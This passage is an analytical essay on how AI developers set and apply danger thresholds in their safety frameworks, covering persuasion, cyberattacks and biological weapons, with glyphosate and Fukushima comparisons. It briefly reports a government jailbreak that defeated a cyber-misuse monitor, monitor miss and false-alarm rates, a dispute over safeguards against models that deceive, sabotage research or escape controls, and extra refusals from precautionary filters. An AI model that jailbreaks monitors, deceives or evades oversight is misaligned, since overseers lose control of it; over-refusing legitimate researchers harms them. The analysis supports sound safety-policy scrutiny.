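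These results weaken some of the possible reasons for leaving persuasion out. AI persuasion can be measured, in percentage points and in dollars, and it is fairly clearly new, because no campaign could hire a debating champion for every voter. The results give OpenAI's critics less support on severity. An assistant that quietly shifts the politics of millions of users is one of the more alarming possibilities, but the effect in this experiment was tiny. Open persuasion works far better, but people can see it happening and end the conversation. Neither study connects a change of opinion to harm on the scale OpenAI requires.

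OpenAI had a reasonable case for not letting persuasion alone stop a release, but a weaker one for dropping the subject from the framework altogether. In the same revision, it created Research Categories for dangers that don't meet its criteria but deserve further study, and included nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It could have put persuasion on the same list, and did not explain why it didn't.

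### Manipulation comes back

By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It says people could misuse highly manipulative models to cause large-scale harm. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings over the course of its conversations, so that one could reasonably expect additional severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory.

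The wording doesn't say how large a change is substantial, and it would probably not cover a model that moved people's opinions on an economic policy by 21 points unless somebody could show how this led to severe harm. Still, it requires the company to check for the danger. Google DeepMind was prepared to publish a rough threshold and improve it later, whereas OpenAI's criteria keep a danger off the main list until good tests for it exist. OpenAI's rule avoids thresholds that nobody can apply, but it also means a company doesn't have to track a danger that it never builds a test for.

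OpenAI now lists harmful manipulation too, as one of four risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets out none for harmful manipulation, saying only that its approach is "exploratory" and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

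The European code calls for signatories to define measurable tiers for every risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's document is a public summary, so the company may have tiers it has not published. Judging by what it has published, European officials got the category back on the list, and OpenAI decided how little the category would require. The APA's 1973 compromise similarly kept the code number but removed most of what it had covered.

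OpenAI has a serious argument for monitoring, however. An influence operation might consist of thousands of posts that are harmless individually but harmful because of who is sending them and how many there are. A test before release can't show either, but it can measure how persuasive a model is, which would help the company decide how closely to monitor it afterwards.

### Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out

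Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers misaligned models, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons, but its core threat models do not include cyberattacks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the reason is that a cyberattack alone is not catastrophic enough. He understands the argument but finds the omission odd, and thinks that in practice a developer has to deal with the danger.

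Anthropic gave a different reason in an earlier version of its policy. It listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed investigation, because it did not yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards should follow. It added that strong safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. The company planned to work out the threshold in a later version, but version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has no threshold for cyber operations.

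In August 2026 OpenAI announced preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and said this had added urgency to its work on safeguards. A comparable finding at Anthropic would not have crossed any threshold in its policy. Anthropic could still have held the model back, and Mowshowitz thinks both companies have made good decisions about what to release and when. But only OpenAI had said beforehand what it would do in such a case, so outsiders could check whether it did.

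The argument that cyberattacks aren't severe enough to need their own category is also weaker than it was. An attack on a single company's computers is rarely a catastrophe, but the Forum argues for including cyberattacks because AI could help someone disrupt several critical systems at once. The possible benefit to defenders isn't unique to cybersecurity either. Biological knowledge helps people develop vaccines, and Anthropic still has a threshold for biological weapons.

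### Is a short list better?

Companies have good reasons to keep these lists short. Every category needs a threat model, tests, safeguards and people to run them, and a team that tracks twenty dangers will track each less closely. A promise to stop developing a model is also more believable if it applies to a few extreme cases. If a framework treated discrimination, bad medical advice and pandemics alike, executives would either halt development constantly or get used to making exceptions. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work cover lesser harms.

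Those other parts do offer some protection. A ban on political campaigning gives OpenAI grounds to close an account, and its investigators can catch an influence operation that no laboratory test would have predicted. For many harms this approach works better, because the company can respond to what people are actually doing.

But moving a danger to another policy also changes what the company has promised the public. OpenAI promises to test major new models in each tracked category and publish the results, and in most categories a model that reaches High can't be released until its safeguards are in place. Those promises stopped applying to persuasion when it left the list. The Model Spec describes how models should behave and usage rules limit what customers may do, but neither commits OpenAI to test how persuasive its next model is before release or to publish the results.

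The reply about enforceability is therefore a good argument for limiting how many dangers can stop a release, but a poor one for no longer measuring the others. A company could keep three or four categories that can halt a model and, for a longer list, run tests and publish the scores. Testing for persuasion would take fairly little work, because researchers have already worked out how to run the experiments.

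## Why can the same model fall into different classes at different companies?

Two companies can track the same danger and still put equally capable models into different classes. Health agencies have disagreed in a similar way about glyphosate, a weedkiller sold as Roundup. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority advised against classifying it as a carcinogen. The US Environmental Protection Agency considers it "not likely" to cause cancer in people.

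### Hazard and risk

The agencies reached different conclusions partly because they were answering different questions. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while a risk is the chance that it will at people's actual exposures. Bleach is equally hazardous in a locked cupboard and in an open cup, but the risk is smaller in the cupboard. IARC classifies hazards. Its experts found "limited" evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in humans, "sufficient" evidence that it does so in laboratory animals, and "strong" evidence that it damages DNA. The resulting class does not measure how likely a farmer is to get cancer after twenty years of spraying.

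The EPA's conclusion, which the advocacy site Genetic Literacy Project quotes, applies "at the doses relevant to human health risk assessment". Both agencies could therefore be right, because glyphosate could be a hazard in IARC's sense and still pose little risk at ordinary doses.

This explanation works less well for Europe, where experts answered much the same question as IARC and reached a different answer. The German risk institute BfR counts exposure when it assesses a pesticide for approval, but the European Union has a separate, legally binding procedure that classifies hazards alone, and EFSA's advice was about that classification. The European Chemicals Agency, which is responsible for it, also rejected IARC's finding, according to a Monsanto petition described in NTD's *Supreme Court Hears Case About Weedkiller Alleged to Cause Cancer*.

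IARC uses publicly available research, and the European assessors also had studies that IARC could not see. The Lincoln Daily News reported in 2015 that EFSA looked only at glyphosate itself, while IARC also considered products that contain it. That difference probably mattered less, because IARC based its animal finding on pure glyphosate and found the evidence of DNA damage equally strong for glyphosate and for the products.

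The agencies also weighed studies differently. Jenkinson, a consultant the newspaper interviewed, said EFSA went by the overall weight of evidence, while IARC would let one positive study outweigh a larger number of negative ones. In November 2026, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released three reviews of existing research, which found strong evidence of cancer in animals and less consistent evidence in humans. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), the reviews used the same body of research as the EPA and differed mainly in the protocol for assessing it. If that is correct, access to different studies cannot fully explain the disagreement.

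Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributes to the disagreement. The difference between hazard and risk explains a good part of the gap between IARC and the EPA, but in Europe most of the gap must come from how studies were chosen and weighed.

### Influence, lawsuits and the label

Each side accuses the other's experts of bias. The Genetic Literacy Project (2024) published an article accusing IARC of misleading people about which chemicals it would review, and of making dubious use of a software tool to justify including glyphosate. The Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns against pesticides, accuses the EPA of repeating the industry's talking points. It adds that a federal court threw out the EPA's cancer finding partly because the agency had not followed its own guidelines. That ruling deserves more weight than the accusations because the judges were not campaigning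 for either side.

IARC's classification led to many lawsuits in the United States. A man named Durnell sued Monsanto in 2019, claiming that two decades of exposure to Roundup had given him cancer, and a Missouri court awarded him $1.25 million, News From The States reported. His case rested on the label's lack of a cancer warning. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that federal law blocks such claims when the EPA has registered a pesticide and approved its label without a warning. The ruling could greatly reduce Monsanto's liability in tens of thousands of other cases, according to WPLN.

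The judges decided whose classification governs the label, but they did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, reported that the EPA expects to finish an updated risk assessment early in 2027. The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, responded that the NIH reviews contain no new data and that the existing data show little sign of a link to cancer. On 5 December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided.

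### Should companies limit abilities or harm?

A capability threshold resembles one of IARC's classes. It describes what a model could do with its protections off, and largely leaves out how many people would try to misuse it, whether they could get access and how well everyone else could defend themselves. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that an AI system must not increase, by more than a certain number of percentage points, the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

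Koessler and her co-authors see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and put its effort where it prevents the most harm. With capability thresholds alone, it might accept far more risk in one area than in another without noticing. Setting the limit beforehand also makes it harder to look at an estimate and then decide it is acceptable. And a company can replace an expensive safeguard with a cheaper one, as long as the risk stays under the limit.

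But the risk is hard to estimate, because there are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about likely attackers. A company that wants to release a model can exploit this uncertainty to get a low estimate, and then use it to give its decision what Koessler and colleagues call an "added veneer of plausibility".

Even with perfect estimates, people would have to agree on how much risk to accept. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly probability of between one in a million and one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

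Tests of what a model can do are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide about a model. This seems sensible while the estimates of harm are so poor. Using risk thresholds this way would also help correct capability thresholds that are too lax or too strict because they ignore likelihood. A threshold could be too strict, for example, if a model has a dangerous ability that no attacker is in a position to use.

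### Three wordings for biological weapons

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the exact wording of the companies' thresholds. The table breaks down each company's lower threshold for biological weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold, from version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | Anthropic (non-novel weapons) | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind (uplift level 1) |
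|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ability? | Individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Novice" actors | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Raised by how much? | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to succeed | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Against what baseline? | None stated | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | None stated in the threshold |
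| For what harm? | Making or obtaining weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and deploying them | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the attacker by how much training the person has, while Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources. A virologist with little money would fit Google DeepMind's description but has too much training to count as a novice. A model that helped only people like that could cross Google DeepMind's threshold and stay below the other two.

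The thresholds also cover different harms. Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a known toxin but couldn't help spread it. OpenAI's threshold covers creating the threat, so the model could count as High. Anthropic's covers both creating and deploying the weapon, so one could argue that the model falls short. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm to expect, which depends partly on how likely an attack is. Its wording is therefore the closest of the three to a risk threshold, though the company presents it as a level of capability.

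None of the three companies quantifies the help. Anterola and colleagues think the lower thresholds mean roughly the same thing, but they consider agreement on vague phrases a weak basis for a common standard. The companies agree less on the higher thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both have one for novel weapons or expert attackers, but Google DeepMind has published no equivalent.

Each company classifies only its own models, so no model officially has two classifications. The closest comparison is between different models classified in 2025. As a precaution, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as above its lower threshold in May, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own threshold. Outsiders cannot tell from the published wording whether Gemini was less useful to an attacker or Google DeepMind had set a higher threshold.

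The evidence on cyberattacks is clearer. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI classed its model as High and introduced safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview would also have been High by OpenAI's definition, but it crossed no threshold at Anthropic because the company had none for cyberattacks.

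### How the baseline changes the answer

Even if their policies used identical wording, companies could classify the same model differently if they compared it with different baselines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice who tries to make a biological weapon has a 2% chance of success without AI, 5% with the models already available, and 6% with a new model.

| Baseline | Chance at baseline | Chance with the new model | Uplift | Added percentage points |
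|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 6% | 3-fold | 4 |
| Models already available | 5% | 6% | 1.2-fold | 1 |

Two companies may both draw the line at a doubling of the novice's chances but measure the increase from different baselines. The one that compares the model with a world without AI will place it above the line, and the one that compares it with existing models will place it below, even if their scientists agree on the result of every experiment.

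Both baselines are defensible. A company deciding whether to release this model needs to know what holding it back would achieve. If attackers can already use the other models, holding this one back would lower a novice's chance of success by one percentage point. But someone who wants to know how dangerous AI has made the world should compare today's risk with the risk in a world without AI. If 50 novices tried in a year, one would succeed without AI, two or three with the existing models, and three with the new one.

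Comparing each model with those already available also lets small increases in risk add up, which OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 prevents. Six releases in a row, each raising the novice's chances 1.2-fold, would take them from 2% to almost 6%, though no single model would come close to doubling them. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version of this problem, in which each company includes its competitors' future models in the baseline. All of them could then behave recklessly, each reasoning that the others would do so anyway.

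A ratio alone can also mislead. Increases from 2% to 6% and from 0.002% to 0.006% are both threefold, but the first adds a thousand times as many successful attacks for the same number of attempts. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to state the increase in absolute terms, and point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

Even a company with a fixed baseline can take competitors into account later, when it decides which safeguards are enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found clauses allowing this in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous ability without equivalent protections, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then be adding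 little to the risk.

### How much do the frameworks pin down?

Stelling and her colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion and supported the scores with quotations. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by doing what others already do.

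The companies scored particularly low on the points that would let an outsider compare classes. Eight of the twelve got 10% or less for putting numbers in their thresholds, and phrases such as "meaningful uplift" usually came without a definition of "meaningful". No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not say what probability of that harm it would accept.

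These scores rate documents, so a careful company that publishes little will do badly, and one that makes good promises and breaks them will do well. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. Their ranking depends on what they chose to count, just as a company's rating of its own model does. They put Meta at 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

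### Could the companies share a floor?

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all companies and a shared way to measure it. Each company could still set a stricter threshold.

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the calculation starts from expected harm, which is the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. The harm that the model adds is the difference between expected harm with the model and expected harm in a world without AI. Another factor adjusts this estimate for how the company releases the model, because a model that anyone can download can be misused much more than one reserved for a few vetted customers.

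For cyberattacks, the method starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. A model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion if it were available to the general public. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut the model's exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

Their proposed lowest rung does not depend on these sums. A model reaches it when it can complete the whole 32-step attack at least some of the time, within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). They chose this point because no model from before 2026 had managed it, and because a company can more easily dispute whether a model succeeds more than 5% of the time than whether it ever succeeds. The budget matters because models get further with more tokens. Higher rungs would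 cover finding software vulnerabilities and breaking into well-defended targets.

They could not set a floor for biological weapons. Their model of an attack has six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker already has a 90% chance of succeeding at planning. Perfect help with planning would raise the overall chance by only a ninth, while help that raises the chance of success at a laboratory stage from 5% to 10% would double it. The floor would therefore have to measure help with obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and none is at once hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover all six stages.

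For automated AI research, they propose a floor based on the speed of progress, which they took from the least demanding of the three companies' thresholds. Any floor that every company can accept may stop standards from falling further, but it does not raise the standards of companies already above it.

### The danger of being precise and wrong

If companies all used the same numbers, they could all be wrong in the same way. The $500 billion estimate could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves, including how much each kind of release exposes a model to misuse, and they left out the ways AI helps defenders. In biology they have nothing to check the estimates against, because there have been practically no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. While companies use different thresholds, one with a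 stricter threshold may catch a danger that another misses, but that protection would disappear if they all adopted the same mistaken floor.

Even the cyber floor is less exact than it appears. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval (a range of plausible success rates) to be above zero, to stop one lucky run from deciding a model's class. But with the type of interval they specify, the lower end is above zero after a single success. One success in ten attempts gives a range of roughly 0.25% to 45%, so the model reaches the floor. That may be a good rule, since one success shows that the model can complete the attack, but it doesn't protect against luck as they intended.

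But people can find mistakes like these because the method is written down. Critics can replace the $500 billion with their own figure and see what changes, which they can't do with a phrase like "significantly help". Anterola and colleagues themselves tried removing all the added harm from phishing and other common, low-skill attacks, where defenders are likely to benefit most from AI, and $18 billion remained.

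The glyphosate dispute suggests that a shared test would not be enough, because scientists who have read the same studies can still disagree about how to weigh the evidence. Companies would also need a common baseline and common rules for interpreting results. A less ambitious first step than a shared threshold would be to publish three estimates for each new model: an attacker's chance of success without AI, with the models already available, and with the new one. Readers could then calculate the uplift over either baseline, wherever the company had drawn its line.

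## How is a model classified when the evidence is inconclusive?

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Over the next month, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), gave the accident three different ratings on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes the scale but leaves the rating to the country where the accident happens. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

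NISA provisionally rated the accident at 4 on 12 March and at 5 on 18 March. On 12 April it raised the rating to 7, which only Chernobyl had received before. A release into the air reaches level 7 if it does as much radiological harm as several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). NISA now estimated the release at 370,000 terabecquerels, and another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, estimated it at 630,000. Chernobyl had released about 5.2 million. Even NISA's estimate was far above the level 7 threshold, and most of the material had escaped in March, while the official rating was still 4 or 5.

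The head of France's nuclear safety authority had already placed the accident at level 6 on 15 March, and ten days later a consultant working for Greenpeace calculated that it had reached level 7. In the regulator's defence, the tsunami had disabled much of the plant's monitoring equipment, and anyone estimating the total release had to work backwards from scattered measurements. But Seiji Shiroya of the Nuclear Safety Commission told The New York Times that an immediate 7 could have caused panic, a reason that would have applied however good the measurements were.

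NISA kept the accident in the highest class it could already prove while nobody knew the size of the release. This did limited damage because the rating did not control the evacuation. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave on 12 March, the day of the first rating. At an AI company, the class decides the protections, so the class a model gets while the evidence is inconclusive matters much more.

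### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had the opposite default. To keep a model under its ordinary protections, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Otherwise, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". According to a footnote, a model might stay in this position for a long time without being demonstrably close to the threshold. To show that a model was far enough below it, Anthropic had to map the most likely threats, run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, and forecast how much more capable further training might make the model.

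Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 that month. Its *Activating ASL-3 protections* presented this as an early step, taken before the company had determined whether the model needed them, and said the company might remove them if further tests cleared the model. But Anthropic's policy required the protections for any model it could not clear, so it had less choice than this suggests. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described the risk it could not rule out as help for "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995.

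Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial in Anthropic's system card for the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group using Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. Every participant made at least one mistake that would have ruined the plan.

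Other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the control score: acceptable. 5 times or more: significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50: clears the model. Above 0.80: counts as crossing | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
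| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing viral DNA that evades screening | Workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

Anthropic had called a result below 2.8 times the control group's score acceptable. The trial result was below that, but the company considered it too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. That was sensible with such small groups. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have been exactly 2.8 times as high as the control group's.

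The upper line was five times the control group's 25%, or 125%, as *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, pointed out. In a reply quoted there, Anthropic concedes that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic had also set an alternative line, a raw gain of 0.8, but a control group at 25% leaves room for a gain of only 0.75. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave it in doubt, but with that control group it could not have shown that a model had crossed the upper line.

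The default didn't remove the need for judgement either. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation, but the company concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic relied on Deloitte's experts, who found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4, and on the planning trial, although that trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet.

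Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how such tests led to the ASL-3 decision. Anthropic called text-based trials substantially weaker than real-world evidence and said it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift outside it. Still, of the seven developers surveyed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic reported a trial of this kind.

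### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry and introduced the safeguards that go with that classification. The agent was the first product OpenAI had released in that class.

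When test results leave doubt, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper research, but the policy's passage on determinations does not specify how to classify the model in the meantime. OpenAI chose the cautious classification in July 2025 without a rule like Anthropic's that would require it to do the same in later cases.

OpenAI's next classifications varied with the type of danger. In August, it classified GPT-5 as High in biology. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* described a coding model as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. The classifications differed because OpenAI's earlier models had each fallen short on at least one of the three cybersecurity tests it used. The company predicted that models would reach High in cybersecurity in the near future, but it kept the lower classification until the scores arrived.

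### Was the caution justified?

A better test of the biological worry, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came out in February 2026. Over the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models while attempting a series of harmless tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

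Four of the people with AI (about 5%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without it (nearly 7%), which was not a significant difference. In Anthropic's trial, Claude more than doubled the score for a written plan. Together, these results suggest that help with planning doesn't carry over easily to laboratory work.

The companies may still have been right to be cautious. So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62, which would be a serious increase. An attacker might also have more time and more practice with AI than these volunteers, and the models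 of December 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025.

The result counts against a confident claim that the 2025 models gave novices a large advantage in the laboratory. Neither company had made that claim. Both had said they couldn't rule out such an advantage, and the trial couldn't rule out a moderate one.

### What does a needless High rating cost?

A precautionary rating gets in the way of people who study diseases or defend computer networks, because their questions resemble an attacker's. When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections, it said they might occasionally block legitimate queries. Sharma and colleagues, who developed the filters, found in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that they raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A virologist would probably run into the filters much more often, since most ordinary traffic has nothing to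 do with biology. Anthropic's exemptions for vetted users help only the laboratories that apply and are approved.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives more detailed figures for cybersecurity. One of the model's safeguards is a monitor that checks conversations for dangerous material. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 88.8% of the answers it should have caught, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged should have been flagged. Everyday traffic is easier to judge, so the real proportion of false alarms may be lower. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer attacks, and offered security professionals a way to avoid them by verifying their identity.

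The monitor's benefit was also limited. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of forbidden cybersecurity requests. OpenAI argued that people who found one would still face account-level monitoring and could lose access.

Whether the precaution is worth it depends on how the two possible mistakes compare. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the expected loss if it has crossed and goes out without the protections, and *C* the cost of protections that turn out to be unnecessary. If the protections work, the higher class is the better bet when

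*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If missing a danger would be 99 times as bad as adding needless protections, the company should choose the higher class whenever it thinks the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1%. The ratio may be larger for a possible pandemic, which makes a strong case for Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to choose the higher class in 2025.

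The same reasoning supports less caution when the higher class means stopping development, because *C* is then enormous. Most of *L* would fall on people outside the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will wait for a higher *p* than the public would want.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity, although the evidence was again mixed. The model reached the preset scores on all three tests, which covered hacking contests, attacks on flawed web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. It solved 80% of the simulated network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI regarded the preset scores as necessary for High but not sufficient. In a separate test by Irregular, an outside security firm, the model solved none of a set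 of complex multi-stage attacks.

The system card therefore describes a precaution that OpenAI took because it could not rule out High capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention this uncertainty when he announced "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of failing to put in place safeguards that this class required to stop the model from acting deceptively or sabotaging research, which are forms of misalignment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's denial. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a breach could have cost OpenAI millions of dollars.

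The argument was about one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the table requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal use. The neighbouring column, which explains the danger, refers to models that could escape OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for a serious attack without a person directing it. OpenAI said that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown the second. It acknowledged in the system card that the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

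OpenAI's reading has some support. The only reason the table gives for these safeguards is the danger from a model with both abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from when the framework was new, also said only that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards.

But the list of required safeguards contains no such condition. The framework also allows OpenAI to argue, in a report on its safeguards against misalignment, that a model lacks the autonomy to do harm. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument in a report for the Safety Advisory Group to review, instead of using it to claim that no report was needed. On the wording alone, the critics had the better case. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

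Even if OpenAI read its clause correctly, it still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for that, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The same system card describes signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks. It also reports that testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

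OpenAI thus handled two uncertainties about the same model in opposite ways. It could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It also could not rule out long-range autonomy, but it required that ability to be demonstrated before the safeguards applied. This requirement saved OpenAI a good deal of work. It was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks.

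The dispute brought no public ruling that month. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 requires little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it, so long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the clause before the release. The legal framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 covers models used only inside the company "in some cases", where they might circumvent oversight, which leaves the company room to decide which cases count.

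### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biological threshold

By late 2026 Anthropic no longer had much doubt about its lower biological threshold, and in September it had treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching that threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgement but doubted that tests of this kind would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

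A novel weapon is harder to test for than a known one, because there is no finished recipe to grade an answer against. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 in 2025, one of its tests for the higher biological level at the time asked unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms, and the company could not say what score should count as passing. It treated a score close to the previous model's as weak evidence of safety, and Opus 4 averaged 0.45 against its predecessor's 0.41. Anthropic warned that this reasoning can miss a model that crosses the threshold, because small gains add up from one model to the next. In early 2026 it reported a similar difficulty with automated research, where ruling out the threshold had come to depend on more subjective judgements than it wanted.

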